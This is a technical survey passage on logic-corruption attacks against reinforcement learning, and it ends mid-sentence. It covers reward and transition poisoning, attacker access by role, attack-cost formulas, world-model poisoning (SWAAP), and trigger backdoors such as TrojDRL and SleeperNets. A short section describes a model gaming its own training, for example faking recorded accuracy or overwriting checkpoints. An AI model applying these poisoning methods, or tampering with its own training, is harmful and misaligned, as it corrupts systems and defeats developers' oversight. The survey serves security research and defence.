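# Logic corruption in reinforcement learning: attacks on the environment and on the learning algorithm

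## What an attacker can change in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a physics simulator or a set of coding tasks, and the environment returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. The agent learns without a list of correct answers, so its behaviour depends on which actions the environment rewards and how the algorithm uses those rewards to change the agent. An attacker who can rewrite either the rewards or the algorithm can choose what the agent learns to do.

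### The training loop

A cleaning robot moves along a corridor three squares long, with a charging dock on the right-hand square. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and in each state it chooses an action, left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0, and moving left from the leftmost square leaves the robot in place. After each action, the environment returns the reward and the next state. A recorded run is called a rollout. The rollout buffer, a component of the training software, stores many rollouts and passes them to the learning step.

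Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and R is the reward function. T is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) defines this return as the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on to the end of the run. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the dock on its third move has a return of 0.81.

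The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose in s. The advantage of an action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the untrained robot picks left and right with equal probability. From the middle square, going right has a value of 1 and going left has a value of about 0.58, because after going left the robot has to wander back. The average is 0.79, so the advantage is +0.21 for going right and −0.21 for going left. The policy update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with the new policy. After enough rounds, the robot drives straight to the dock. Some algorithms, such as Deep Q-Networks, learn Q directly and skip the advantage, but they rely on the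 same records of states, actions and rewards.

An attacker can change any part of this loop. If the attacker adds a reward of 0.5 for every move left from the middle square, the signs of the advantages flip, and the advantage of moving left becomes +0.19. A robot fully trained on these rewards shuttles between the left and middle squares forever instead of docking, because shuttling has a return of 2.63 and docking has a return of 1. An attacker who cannot change the rewards could swap the effects of the two actions in the middle square of the training corridor. The robot would then learn to press left there to reach the dock, and in the real corridor it would shuttle as before. Or the attacker could leave every reward and transition unchanged and reverse one sign in the code that computes the advantage, and the robot would learn to keep away from the dock.

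In its overview of earlier attacks, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) names most of these changes: reward poisoning, manipulation of transition dynamics, and action poisoning, in which the attacker changes the agent's action before the environment applies it. It also distinguishes attackers who know the environment's rules in advance from those who must learn them by interacting with it.

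### The term "logic corruption"

The term "logic corruption" goes back to *SoK* (systematization of knowledge), a 2016 survey of machine learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. They sorted attacks on training by what the attacker can change. One group alters the training data by inserting new examples or changing existing ones. For reinforcement learning they added a single sentence: the adversary "may modify the environment in which the agent is evolving". They kept the name logic corruption for tampering with the learning algorithm itself, and judged attackers who can do this "very powerful and difficult to defend against". In the version published in 2018, they rank access to training from weaker to stronger: reading the data, injecting data, modifying data, and logic corruption. They add that the strongest attack is sometimes easy, if the attacker colludes with an untrusted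 component of the training system.

Most later surveys kept the narrow sense. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes an adversary able to "meddle with the learning algorithm", and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) has much the same definition. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) ranks "altering the learning logic" as the most advanced attack on the training phase. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, classed logic corruption as a form of direct poisoning. NIST withdrew that draft in March 2023. Its current taxonomy, NIST (2025), lists six attacker capabilities, none of them called logic corruption. They include "training data control", "model control" and "source code control", the last of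 which covers the algorithm's code, its random number generator and third-party libraries.

Later publications use the term "logic corruption" differently. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) extends it to changes in a model's parameters and hyper-parameters, and calls it the most dangerous ability an attacker can have but also the most improbable. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies it to changes in a model's parameters or structure, but gives the example of adversarial traffic signs in the training data, which the 2016 scheme would count as ordinary data poisoning. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* departs furthest from the original meaning, saying that logic corruption "modifies the model's learning environment".

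That last wording fits reinforcement learning rather well, though it may have been only a loose paraphrase. A classifier learns from examples that exist before training starts, so the data and the algorithm are easy to tell apart. A reinforcement learner's environment is usually a program that produces the data during training, so changing one of its rules affects every later sample that falls under that rule. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalizes this. The attacker builds an "adversarial MDP" that matches the true one except for its reward function, and adds the difference Δ = r̂ − r to each true reward r. The agent receives only r̂, so its learning algorithm works as designed but trains on the adversarial MDP instead of the true one.

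Logic corruption here means any change to the rules under which a learner trains, whether in its environment or in its learning algorithm. The older distinction still matters for defence, because a learning algorithm built to tolerate false rewards does not protect against an attacker who rewrites it.

### Who holds which kind of access

Few attackers can change every part of a reinforcement learning system. In the 2018 version of their paper, Papernot and colleagues suggest deciding how far to trust each party around a system (data owners, system providers, customers, outsiders). Reinforcement learning involves more parties, and what each can access depends on how the training software divides the work.

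Rathbun and colleagues note that common robotics simulators, such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the rewards. A malicious simulator author therefore can't see or change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues call this an "inner loop" position, in which the attacker must decide on each change during the run, without knowing what will follow. An "outer loop" attacker edits stored rollouts after seeing how they turned out, which is easier but usually requires malware with access to the memory of the victim's machine. The maintainer of a training library gets a similar view of the data without breaking in, because users install the library themselves. Vyas and colleagues demonstrated this with a compromised rollout buffer.

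A cloud provider that runs the training on its own machines has access to all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who adds poisoned examples to a client's training set and deletes them after training, so that a later inspection of the data would not reveal them. An insider at the developer may have similar access to the data, training code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes the insider's employer as honest and as having controls, so the insider has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests.

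The customer of a training service can also be the attacker. *Bait* (2026) studies a service in which the customer supplies the environment and the provider trains, stores and serves the resulting model. A malicious customer's environment draws harmful instructions with probability p and harmless ones otherwise, so the provider ends up hosting a harmful model on its own servers. The weakest attacker is another agent that shares the environment. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) assumes that this agent is a ready-made policy obtained from outside, which reads its own observations and influences the victim only through its actions. A harmless agent would have the same access.

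| Attacker | States | Transitions | Rewards | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator author | read, write | read, write | none, if the user computes them | none | none |
| Library maintainer (rollout buffer) | read, write | none | read, write | write, in the maintainer's own component | only through training |
| Cloud provider | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
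| Insider at the developer | read, write, within the job's privileges | same | same | same, subject to review | same |
| Customer of a training service | write | write | write, if the environment computes them | none | none; uses the model through an interface |
| Another agent in the environment | read, own observations only | influence through its own actions | influence through its own actions | none | none |

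The entries for simulators and libraries are minimums. Both are programs running on the victim's machine, so an attacker willing to risk discovery could make them do more.

Some attackers don't need access to the training process. Vyas and colleagues also consider someone who takes a finished model, alters its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) adds the owner of a web page or tool. When a "teacher" agent visits the page while generating demonstrations, content on the page causes it to produce bad ones, which end up in another model's training data.

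It is debatable how much of this defenders should address first. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, and treats data poisoning before or after pre-training as the main route. That may well be right for language models trained on enormous collections of scraped text, but it is less convincing for a robot trained entirely in one downloaded simulator.

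### What the attacker wants

The attacker's crudest aim is to make the agent perform worse. NIST classes these as availability attacks, and *AI Integrity* calls them sabotage. Any behaviour that earns a low return serves the attacker, so the damage tends to show as soon as someone tests the agent on its real task.

A more demanding attacker wants the agent to follow a particular target policy in every state, as with the shuttling robot. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) studies how an attacker can force such a policy by changing rewards or transitions. The forced policy may still perform tolerably, so a test of average return can miss it. Someone who watches the agent and knows what it should do is more likely to notice.

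A backdoor changes a policy's behaviour only when a trigger is present. For example, a backdoored robot with a camera docks normally unless it sees a certain sticker, the trigger, which makes it drive left. Rathbun and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as quantities to minimise. Here δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the action the attacker wants, π⁺ is the backdoored policy, and π is the policy that clean training would have produced. For attack success, the attacker minimises the average over states of 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability that the triggered agent takes any action other than a⁺. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the distance from a⁺ replaces this probability. For stealth, the attacker minimises the average gap between the values of π⁺ and π in the true, trigger-free environment. When that gap is near zero, tests of ordinary performance cannot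 distinguish the two policies.

NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of data both in training and in use, since someone has to present the trigger later. *AI Integrity* describes a variant without this requirement, the "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for the attacker's interests with no specific trigger. This variant doesn't fit neatly as either a backdoor or a forced policy.

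### Two neighbouring problems

An attacker can also leave training alone and perturb what a trained agent observes, which security researchers call evasion or a test-time attack. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* distinguishes test-time attacks, which change the agent's decisions by changing its inputs, from poisoning, which changes the policy itself. A backdoor can look much like evasion when it is used, because both involve an altered input. But a backdoor attacker creates a weakness during training, while an attacker using evasion has to find one the agent already has.

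The other related problem, known as reward gaming or reward hacking, involves no outside attacker. Agents often find ways to collect reward that their designers did not intend. If a designer had added the extra 0.5 in the corridor by mistake, the robot would have shuttled in the same way, and nobody could have told the two cases apart by watching it. They differ in who wrote the number and why, which one would have to learn from the history of the code.

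Language models that can edit files make this boundary harder to maintain. *The Missing Half* (2026) classifies ways a model might interfere with its own training without an attacker, including changing a recorded accuracy from 75% to 99%, adding test data to the training set, altering configurations or source code, and overwriting saved copies of the model. Several of these would be logic corruption in the strict 2016 sense if an outsider did them. *AI Integrity* already lists misaligned AI agents among its threat actors, and a defence that checks whether the training code has changed can do so without first determining whether a person or the model changed it.

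## Changing rewards and transition rules to force a chosen policy

An attacker can change the corridor in many ways to make the robot shuttle instead of docking. The victim is more likely to notice a large change, so a careful attacker looks for the smallest one that still produces the target policy. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) formulated this search as an optimisation problem for attackers who change either rewards or transitions. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) extended it to attackers who change both at once, and to agents that discount later rewards.

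### The optimisation problem

The attacker starts from the true environment, with reward function R and transition rule P, and designs a poisoned one with R̂ and P̂. Rakhsha and colleagues score a policy π by ρ(π), its average reward per step. With discounting, ρ is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 is a score of 1. The attack succeeds if the target policy π† satisfies the following condition in the poisoned environment:

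ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

The margin ε matters because an agent that learns from limited experience can't reliably tell two nearly equal policies apart.

Each pair of a state s and an action a adds to the cost of the attack. Its share is

Cᵣ · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + Cₚ · Σ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)|,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. A norm then combines the shares into one number. The ℓ₁ norm adds them up, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest. The weights Cᵣ and Cₚ express how costly each kind of change is to the attacker. An infinite Cₚ leaves only reward changes. An infinite Cᵣ leaves only transition changes, which is the position of a simulator author who never touches the reward code. Some applications also favour changes to transitions. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand in a market determine the next state, and an outsider can influence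 both.

Another constraint keeps every transition probability at or above a fraction δ of its original value, so any transition that was possible before the attack remains possible. The proofs rely on this constraint because they require every policy to eventually visit every state.

The full success condition compares the target policy with every other policy. An environment with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's 100 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state.

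This holds because a policy that is not optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state, which is a standard fact about MDPs. No such change improves a target policy that outscores all its neighbours, so the target is optimal. Suppose another policy differs from the target in five states, and only the actions that these two policies use are allowed. Some single change improves the other policy, and it must be a switch to the target's action in one of those five states. Four such switches produce a policy that differs from the target in only one state, so it is a neighbour of the target, and it scores at least as well as the policy before the switches. The target outscores this neighbour by ε, so it outscores the original policy by at least ε.

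Rakhsha and colleagues point out that a teacher who wants to help an agent learn a particular policy solves the same mathematical problem as an attacker. Reward shaping, an older technique, instead aims to speed up learning by changing the rewards without changing the best policy.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in state A with γ = 0.9. The action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A. The action "go" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever and offers no further choice. Staying forever has a return of 10. B is worth 5, so going has a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The scores are 1 and 0.45, so the agent stays if there is no attack, but the attacker wants it to go.

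To make "go" best by a margin of 0.1, the attacker must lower the score of staying from 1 to 0.35, which means cutting the reward of "stay" by 0.65. This is the smallest total change to the rewards that works. If only the largest single change counts, the attacker can halve it by cutting the reward of "stay" by 0.325 and raising the rewards of "go" and of B by 0.325 each. The scores become 0.675 for staying and 0.775 for going, again a margin of 0.1.

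No change to the transitions between A and B can force the target policy. "Go" already leads to B, the better state for an agent that follows that policy. The attacker could make "stay" lead to B as well, but the agent would then collect a reward of 1 on the way, so "stay" would return 5.5 and "go" only 4.5. If "stay" leads sometimes to A and sometimes to B, its return lies between 5.5 and 10. Making B lead back to A would only lower the return of the target policy, which earns all its reward in B.

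Now add a state C that pays −1 a step forever and is therefore worth −10. If "stay" leads to C with probability p and otherwise remains in A, its return is

(1 − 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The two actions tie at p = 4.2%, and the margin reaches 0.1 at p = 5.35%. Such a small probability is enough because an agent that keeps staying faces the risk at every step and, on average, falls into C permanently after about 19 steps.

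Rakhsha and colleagues set Cᵣ = 3 and Cₚ = 1 in their experiments. With those weights, the attack cost is 1.95 for the reward cut of 0.65 and 0.107 for the redirection to C (twice 5.35%, because the probability taken from A and the probability added to C both count). The comparison depends heavily on the weights, which are a modelling choice, not a measurement of what a victim would notice. The example also breaks the assumption that every policy visits every state, because the agent never leaves B or C. Adding a small chance of jumping to a random state would satisfy that assumption.

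### What an attack must cost, and when it is impossible

The figure of 0.65 is an instance of a general formula. For a state s and a non-target action a, let π′ be the neighbour policy that takes a in s, and let μ(s) be the share of time, discounted if γ is below 1, that π′ spends in s. The reward cut that this action needs is

χ(s, a) = (ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s),

or zero if that number is negative. In the example it is (1 − 0.45 + 0.1) / 1. The division by μ(s) is there because a cut in a state that π′ rarely visits has little effect on its score, so the cut has to be larger.

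Lowering every non-target reward by its χ always works, as *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* proves for agents that maximise average reward. A reward-only attack is therefore possible for any target policy, and the cheapest one costs no more than the norm of all the χ values. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every attack, whatever mixture of changes it uses:

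cost ≥ (1 − γ + γδα) / (2/Cᵣ + γ·D/Cₚ) × the largest χ at ε = 0.

Here D is the gap between the values of the best and worst states under the target policy, and α measures how much the next-state distributions of any two actions, in any two states, overlap. A wide gap D lowers the bound, because moving a little probability from a good state to a bad one then removes a lot of value. The bound can be very loose. In the example without C, if the attacker can change only rewards and Cᵣ = 1, the bound is about 0.03, while the smallest reward change that forces the target policy has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.325.

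Transition-only attacks have no such guarantee. If every state and action gives the same reward, all policies score the same whatever the transitions, so the target policy cannot beat the others by the required margin. Nearly constant rewards cause the same problem. The 2020 paper gives a sufficient condition for success and an attack that works when the condition holds. The attacker picks the state with the lowest value under the target policy as a sink and makes competing actions more likely to lead there. This works if the sink's value is low enough to offset any advantage of the competing action and still leave the required margin. C is such a sink. Without C, the lowest-value state is A, where "stay" already leads.

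An attacker who can change both rewards and transitions never has a higher attack cost than one who can change only one of them, since the other can always be left alone, and the cost is often lower. The construction in the 2021 paper ranks the states by value and moves probability from the highest-valued to the lowest-valued as long as changing transitions has the lower attack cost, which holds while γ·Cᵣ times the difference in value exceeds 2·Cₚ. It then makes any remaining change by cutting rewards.

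The experiments use two very small environments. The first is a chain of four states with two actions, left and right, which work as intended 90% of the time and otherwise send the agent to a random state. The second is a navigation task with nine states. In the chain, with γ = 0.99, transition-only attacks became impossible once the required margin passed 0.75, while every attack that could change rewards remained possible but needed larger changes as the margin grew. In both environments, the joint attack could succeed with much smaller changes than an attack on rewards or transitions alone.

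To see how the computation grows, Rakhsha and colleagues lengthened the chain and timed the search for each attack, in seconds:

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 14.98 | 126.97 |
| Joint | 8.35 | 42.45 | 273.20 |
| Joint, target actions untouched | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.27 |

The reward-only problem is convex, so standard software finds the best answer quickly. Changing transitions also changes how often each policy visits each state, which makes the general problem non-convex. The times for the transition-only and joint attacks are therefore for approximate solutions. If the attacker changes only the rewards and transitions of non-target actions, the problem becomes convex again and splits into a separate small problem for each of those actions.

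### Attacking a planner and attacking a learner

So far the victim has been a planner, an agent that receives the whole poisoned environment as a model and computes the best policy for it. The attacker makes the change once, before planning starts, and is penalized according to how much the poisoned environment differs from the original. Researchers usually measure this difference with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one rule.

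A learner has to discover the environment's rules by acting. The attacker sits between the learner and the environment and, at every step, replaces the true reward and next state with ones drawn from the poisoned environment. A learner that keeps exploring may never settle on one policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure success by degree, using the mismatch, which is the share of the first T steps in which the learner's action differs from the target policy's. The attack cost becomes the average over time of the changes the attacker actually made, usually measured with the ℓ₁ norm.

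For a learner that maximises average reward, the expected mismatch after T steps is at most

μ_max / (ε·T) × (expected regret + 2·V_max).

Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected in T steps minus the reward the learner collected, both in the poisoned environment. V_max is the largest absolute state value under the target policy, and μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour policy spends in the state where it deviates. If regret grows more slowly than T, the mismatch shrinks towards zero. A competent learner is therefore easier to steer, because it more quickly finds the best policy for whatever environment it experiences. Learners built to tolerate corruption are designed to weaken this link. A larger ε also reduces the mismatch but requires larger changes.

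An attack that needs only small changes against a planner can require a much larger total change against a learner. In the version of the worked example that changes three rewards by 0.325 each, a learner that has adopted "go" collects the raised reward of B at every step, so the attacker has to keep adding 0.325 indefinitely. If the attacker instead cuts only the reward for "stay" by 0.65, it changes a reward only when the learner tries "stay", which happens less and less often. Attacks on learners therefore leave all rewards and transitions of the target policy's actions unchanged, so the average change per step falls along with the mismatch.

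The experimental results match this. Against UCRL, a learner with guaranteed low regret, both the mismatch and the average cost kept falling in the four-state and nine-state environments. Against Q-learning with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, they fell and then levelled off, because that learner never stops trying other actions. The unrestricted joint attack had the lowest cost against a planner, but in these experiments its total cost grew in proportion to time.

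### Attackers who know less

All these results assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions exactly, but not the learner's algorithm. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes two levels of knowledge about the learner. A "monitoring" attacker corresponds to the white-box attacker in ordinary machine learning, who knows the victim's model. A "tapping" attacker watches and alters what passes between the learner and the environment without knowing the learner's parameters.

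An attacker who only wants to do damage needs very little knowledge. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, tested an attacker who knows nothing about the learner and reverses the sign of the reward, with probability p, whenever the agent reaches a goal. They used 50 random grids of 20 by 20 cells, with goals 20 to 25 steps from the start, and began the attack after 1,000 episodes of normal learning. At p = 0.3, performance dropped sharply, but agents with low exploration rates partly recovered because they reached the goal often enough to collect more true rewards than false ones. Above p = 0.4, the learned policies were all wrong.

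Attacking more often required fewer attacks in total. At p = 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 attacks to ruin the agents that explored most, whereas at p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough for any agent that still followed a learned policy. Attacking in every episode took the fewest attacks. Several false rewards in a row change the agent's value estimates before true rewards can correct them, and once the agent stops reaching the goal, the attacker has no more rewards to falsify.

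*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* extended this kind of attack to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables of values. Earlier data poisoning attacks needed a finite set of states and actions. In this paper, the attacker knows neither the environment's dynamics nor the learning algorithm, and corrupts the reward in a small fraction of training steps, again to make the agent learn a policy that performs badly.

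An attacker needs more information to force a particular policy. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a sequence of learners that take turns in the same environment. The attacker sees only the learners' states, actions and rewards. It uses the early learners to explore the environment, and then attacks. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) object in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* that it is hard to decide when to switch from exploring to attacking.

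Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, get the information by practising on a substitute. They change only transitions because, they argue, many robots compute rewards from built-in sensors that an outsider can't reach. Their attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the victim's current policy, adjusts the environment's settings, lets the victim train for a while, and repeats. Its penalty each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which measures the distance between the victim's behaviour in the altered environment and the behaviour of an agent following the target policy in the original environment. Reducing this distance moves the victim towards the target policy and keeps the environment close to its original state.

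The attacker learns this strategy on a proxy agent whose algorithm it knows, then uses it on a victim whose algorithm it doesn't know. Xu and colleagues argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm only affects how quickly an agent finds it. The argument holds for learners that eventually find the best policy, which are also the learners the regret bound covers.

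Xu and colleagues tested the attack in a grid world with hills, where each move reduces the reward by 1 and its chance of success depends on the difference in height between neighbouring cells. The attacker raised and lowered cells to force a chosen path. By the end of training, the victim took the attacker's chosen action in 95% of the targeted states, compared with 85% and 40% for two versions of an earlier reward-poisoning attack. In a second grid with two goals, the new attack reached 94%. Attack strategies trained on one of three algorithms (Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo) exceeded 80% within 3,000 steps on victims that used the others. Q-learning was the best algorithm to train on and Monte Carlo the worst, which they attribute partly to how much each one explores. When the attacker had to infer the victim's policy from its recorded actions, the attack worked about as well but took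 longer.

These percentages support only limited conclusions. The network that sets the heights has 16 outputs, which suggests a grid of 16 cells, and Xu and colleagues call the domain "quite simplistic". Some of the changes are also large. In the two-goal grid, the attack added 0.793 to the probability that one action leaves the agent standing still. The attacker also needs to know the environment's dynamics. A follow-up paper, *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), drops that requirement, but Li and colleagues criticize it for giving no workable way to adjust the settings that control the transitions.

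Li and colleagues alter the records of transitions instead. When the victim takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, their attacker replaces s′ with probability δ(s, a) by a state drawn at random from those that a can reach from s. (This δ has nothing to do with the δ in the earlier constraint.) The victim then learns from the mixture

(1 − δ) · P(s′ | s, a) + δ · (1/n),

where n is the number of reachable states. The attacker doesn't need to know P, only which states are reachable, and never reports a transition that couldn't happen. This limits what the attack can do. In the worked example "stay" can reach only A, so the attacker has no false next state to offer and must rely on rewards. As the victim trains, the attacker uses the same stream of data to improve its choice of δ and of the false rewards, penalising both kinds of change and requiring the target action to have the highest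 value by a fixed gap.

The only test was one small maze, with γ = 0.9 and five repetitions. Without the attack, the agent turns right at the starting square. The attacker wanted it to go down, through squares that carry a penalty of 5, and the Q-learning victim learned to do so, with exactly the required gap of 1.0 between the values of the two actions. But in every round the environment supplied one transition for every state and action. A real learner sees only the states it visits, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes attacking an exploring agent difficult. Li and colleagues do not prove that their method converges, leaving that to later work.

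### Poisoning a learned world model

Some agents learn the transition rule. They train a neural network, called the world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action, and choose actions by simulating their consequences in this model. An attacker who falsifies the training data can therefore change the simulated environment in which the agent plans. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) introduces such an attack, called SWAAP.

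In the threat model, a developer trains a world model on a large clean dataset and later fine-tunes it on data from a deployed robot or a simulator. The attacker can write to the fine-tuning data, for example through a compromised logging system. In the main experiments, the model was trained on a million clean transitions and then fine-tuned on 5,000 more. The attacker could alter 10% of those 5,000, or about 0.05% of all the data. In each altered transition, the attacker changes only the next state, not the current state, action or reward. The attacker also has a copy of the model's weights and a clean copy of the environment, a worst-case assumption that is realistic mainly for models with public weights.

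The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker searches for a harmful world model, one whose predictions stay close to the truth but lead the planner to actions with a low return in the real environment. To guide this search, Hu and colleagues derive a formula for how the expected return changes with the world model's weights. In the second stage, the attacker picks the records that fit the harmful model worst and replaces their next states with false ones, chosen so that fine-tuning on the altered data moves the victim's weights towards those of the harmful model. A stealth term, with a weight between 0 and 1, keeps each false state about as far from the true one as the clean model's predictions usually are.

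Most of the tests attacked TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that simulates 512 possible action sequences, three steps ahead, before each move. The tests covered 12 simulated control tasks, including walking humanoids and robot arms. The table gives average returns for six of them. The baseline uses random changes in place of the harmful model, and the last column gives the returns when the attacker installs the harmful model directly.

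| Task | Clean | Random changes | SWAAP | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3574 | 3024 | 2771 | 2743 |
| Arm pushing an object | 1784 | 1476 | 1641 | 1464 |
| Arm stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

Across the 12 tasks, SWAAP lowered the return by 4% to 25%. Hu and colleagues describe the damage as substantial, which is fair for the running dog but overstates the effect on the cheetah. In two tasks, pushing and stacking, the random changes did more harm than the planned ones. These figures come from settings that favour stealth, and the attack does more damage with a lower stealth weight.

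The evidence on stealth is also mixed. The average distance between recorded next states and the clean model's predictions barely changed (from 0.051 to 0.052 for the running dog), but that average covers all 5,000 records, of which nine in ten are genuine. A detector that accumulates prediction errors along a trajectory is a better test. On the pushing task, at the main setting, it scored 0.509 at separating poisoned from clean data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the stealth weight at 0.1, the score rose to 0.864. The TRIM defence, which drops the worst-fitting records before each update, made the damage worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that it removed genuine records and kept false ones.

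The poisoned model is easier to recognise once the robot is running, but by then the harmful behaviour may already have occurred. On the pushing task, its prediction error was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model. Hu and colleagues also report that the attack weakens as the amount of clean fine-tuning data grows, and they don't rule out that stronger detectors could catch it.

SWAAP works at a far larger scale than the grid experiments, but it only lowers the return and doesn't force a chosen policy. Hu and colleagues explain that forcing a policy may be impossible even when the attacker knows which one to induce, because there may be no world model close to the true dynamics under which a planner would choose it. The simpler example of states A and B has the same obstacle, since no change to the transitions between them makes "go" the better action.

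## Planting hidden triggers through a malicious simulator

A backdoor attacker can leave most of the environment unchanged, whereas an attacker who wants to force a policy in every state has to outweigh the true rewards everywhere, which may require large changes or be impossible. If the trigger is a sticker, the learning algorithm treats the middle square of the corridor with a sticker as a different state from the same square without one, so the attacker can give the stickered square its own rules.

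### Two aims, one altered environment

A backdoor attack aims to make the agent take the target action a⁺ in every triggered state δ(s) and perform as well as the cleanly trained policy π when the trigger is absent. The attack success rate estimates how well the attack meets the first aim, and the attacked agent's average return without the trigger does the same for the second. A policy with continuous actions almost never outputs a⁺ exactly, so Rathbun and colleagues count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of the target. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also requires the clean policy π to perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger might only expose a weakness the agent already had.

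The attacker can encode both aims in a single altered MDP, M′ = (S ∪ S_δ, A, R′, T′, γ), where S_δ is the set of triggered states. At each step the environment transitions as usual, but with probability β the agent then observes δ(s′) instead of the next state s′. The attacker must choose R′ and T′ so that any optimal policy in M′ takes a⁺ in every triggered state and is optimal in the true environment M in every ordinary state. A correct, unmodified learning algorithm that looks for the best policy in M′ then achieves both aims.

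The proofs behind the later attacks have this form, so they apply to optimal policies. A neural network trained for a limited time may not learn an optimal policy, and only experiments can show how close it gets. The proofs also require that no triggered state occurs naturally, though in practice an attack can still work if such states are rare.

### Fixed rewards

TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues describe as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, uses a simple R′ that gives the agent +1 for the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action there. The penalty matters because the policy update depends on the advantage. If every action in a triggered state had a high return, V would be high too, and the target action would have no advantage over the others.

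The attack has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the attacker runs the training for the victim and can change the agent's actions as well as states and rewards. The attacker makes the agent take the target action in half of the triggered states and some other action in the rest, so the learner often sees the rewards for both. In the weak version, the attacker controls only the environment, so it can alter states and rewards but must wait for the agent to try the target action by itself.

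Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, using a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. In the targeted attacks, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states was enough to make the agents take the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. In Breakout, a clean agent shown the patch continuously lasted 723 frames on average before losing a life, while agents trained under the strong and weak attacks lasted 24 and 26 frames. Without the patch, the attacked agents played about as well as the clean agent.

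A customer who outsources the training sees only the finished model, which performs normally. One who trains in a tampered environment can see the training data, but would have to find the one frame in 4,000 that has a patch in the corner. The tampered rewards are easier to notice. They stay within the range from −1 to +1 that Kiourti and colleagues treat as normal, but a reward of −1 is suspicious in a game that never deducts points.

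### Why fixed rewards can fail

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that no fixed pair of rewards, +c and −c, works in every environment. In its first counterexample, the target action ends the run and another action continues it. The attacker gives a reward of +c for the target action and −c for the other. But an agent that continues the run can earn +c repeatedly in later triggered states. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, continuing has the higher return however large c is, so the agent does not learn the target action.

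The second counterexample shows a failure of stealth. A short path and a long path lead to the same goal, and without the attack the short one is better. The long path passes through more states, so an agent on it meets the trigger more often and collects more bonuses. The long path becomes better once γ exceeds 1 − β. If triggers appear on 1% of steps, this happens for any γ above 0.99, and the agent then takes the long path even when no trigger is present.

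The SleeperNets attack fixes both problems by adjusting each false reward to the agent's own expected returns. In a triggered state, the reward is

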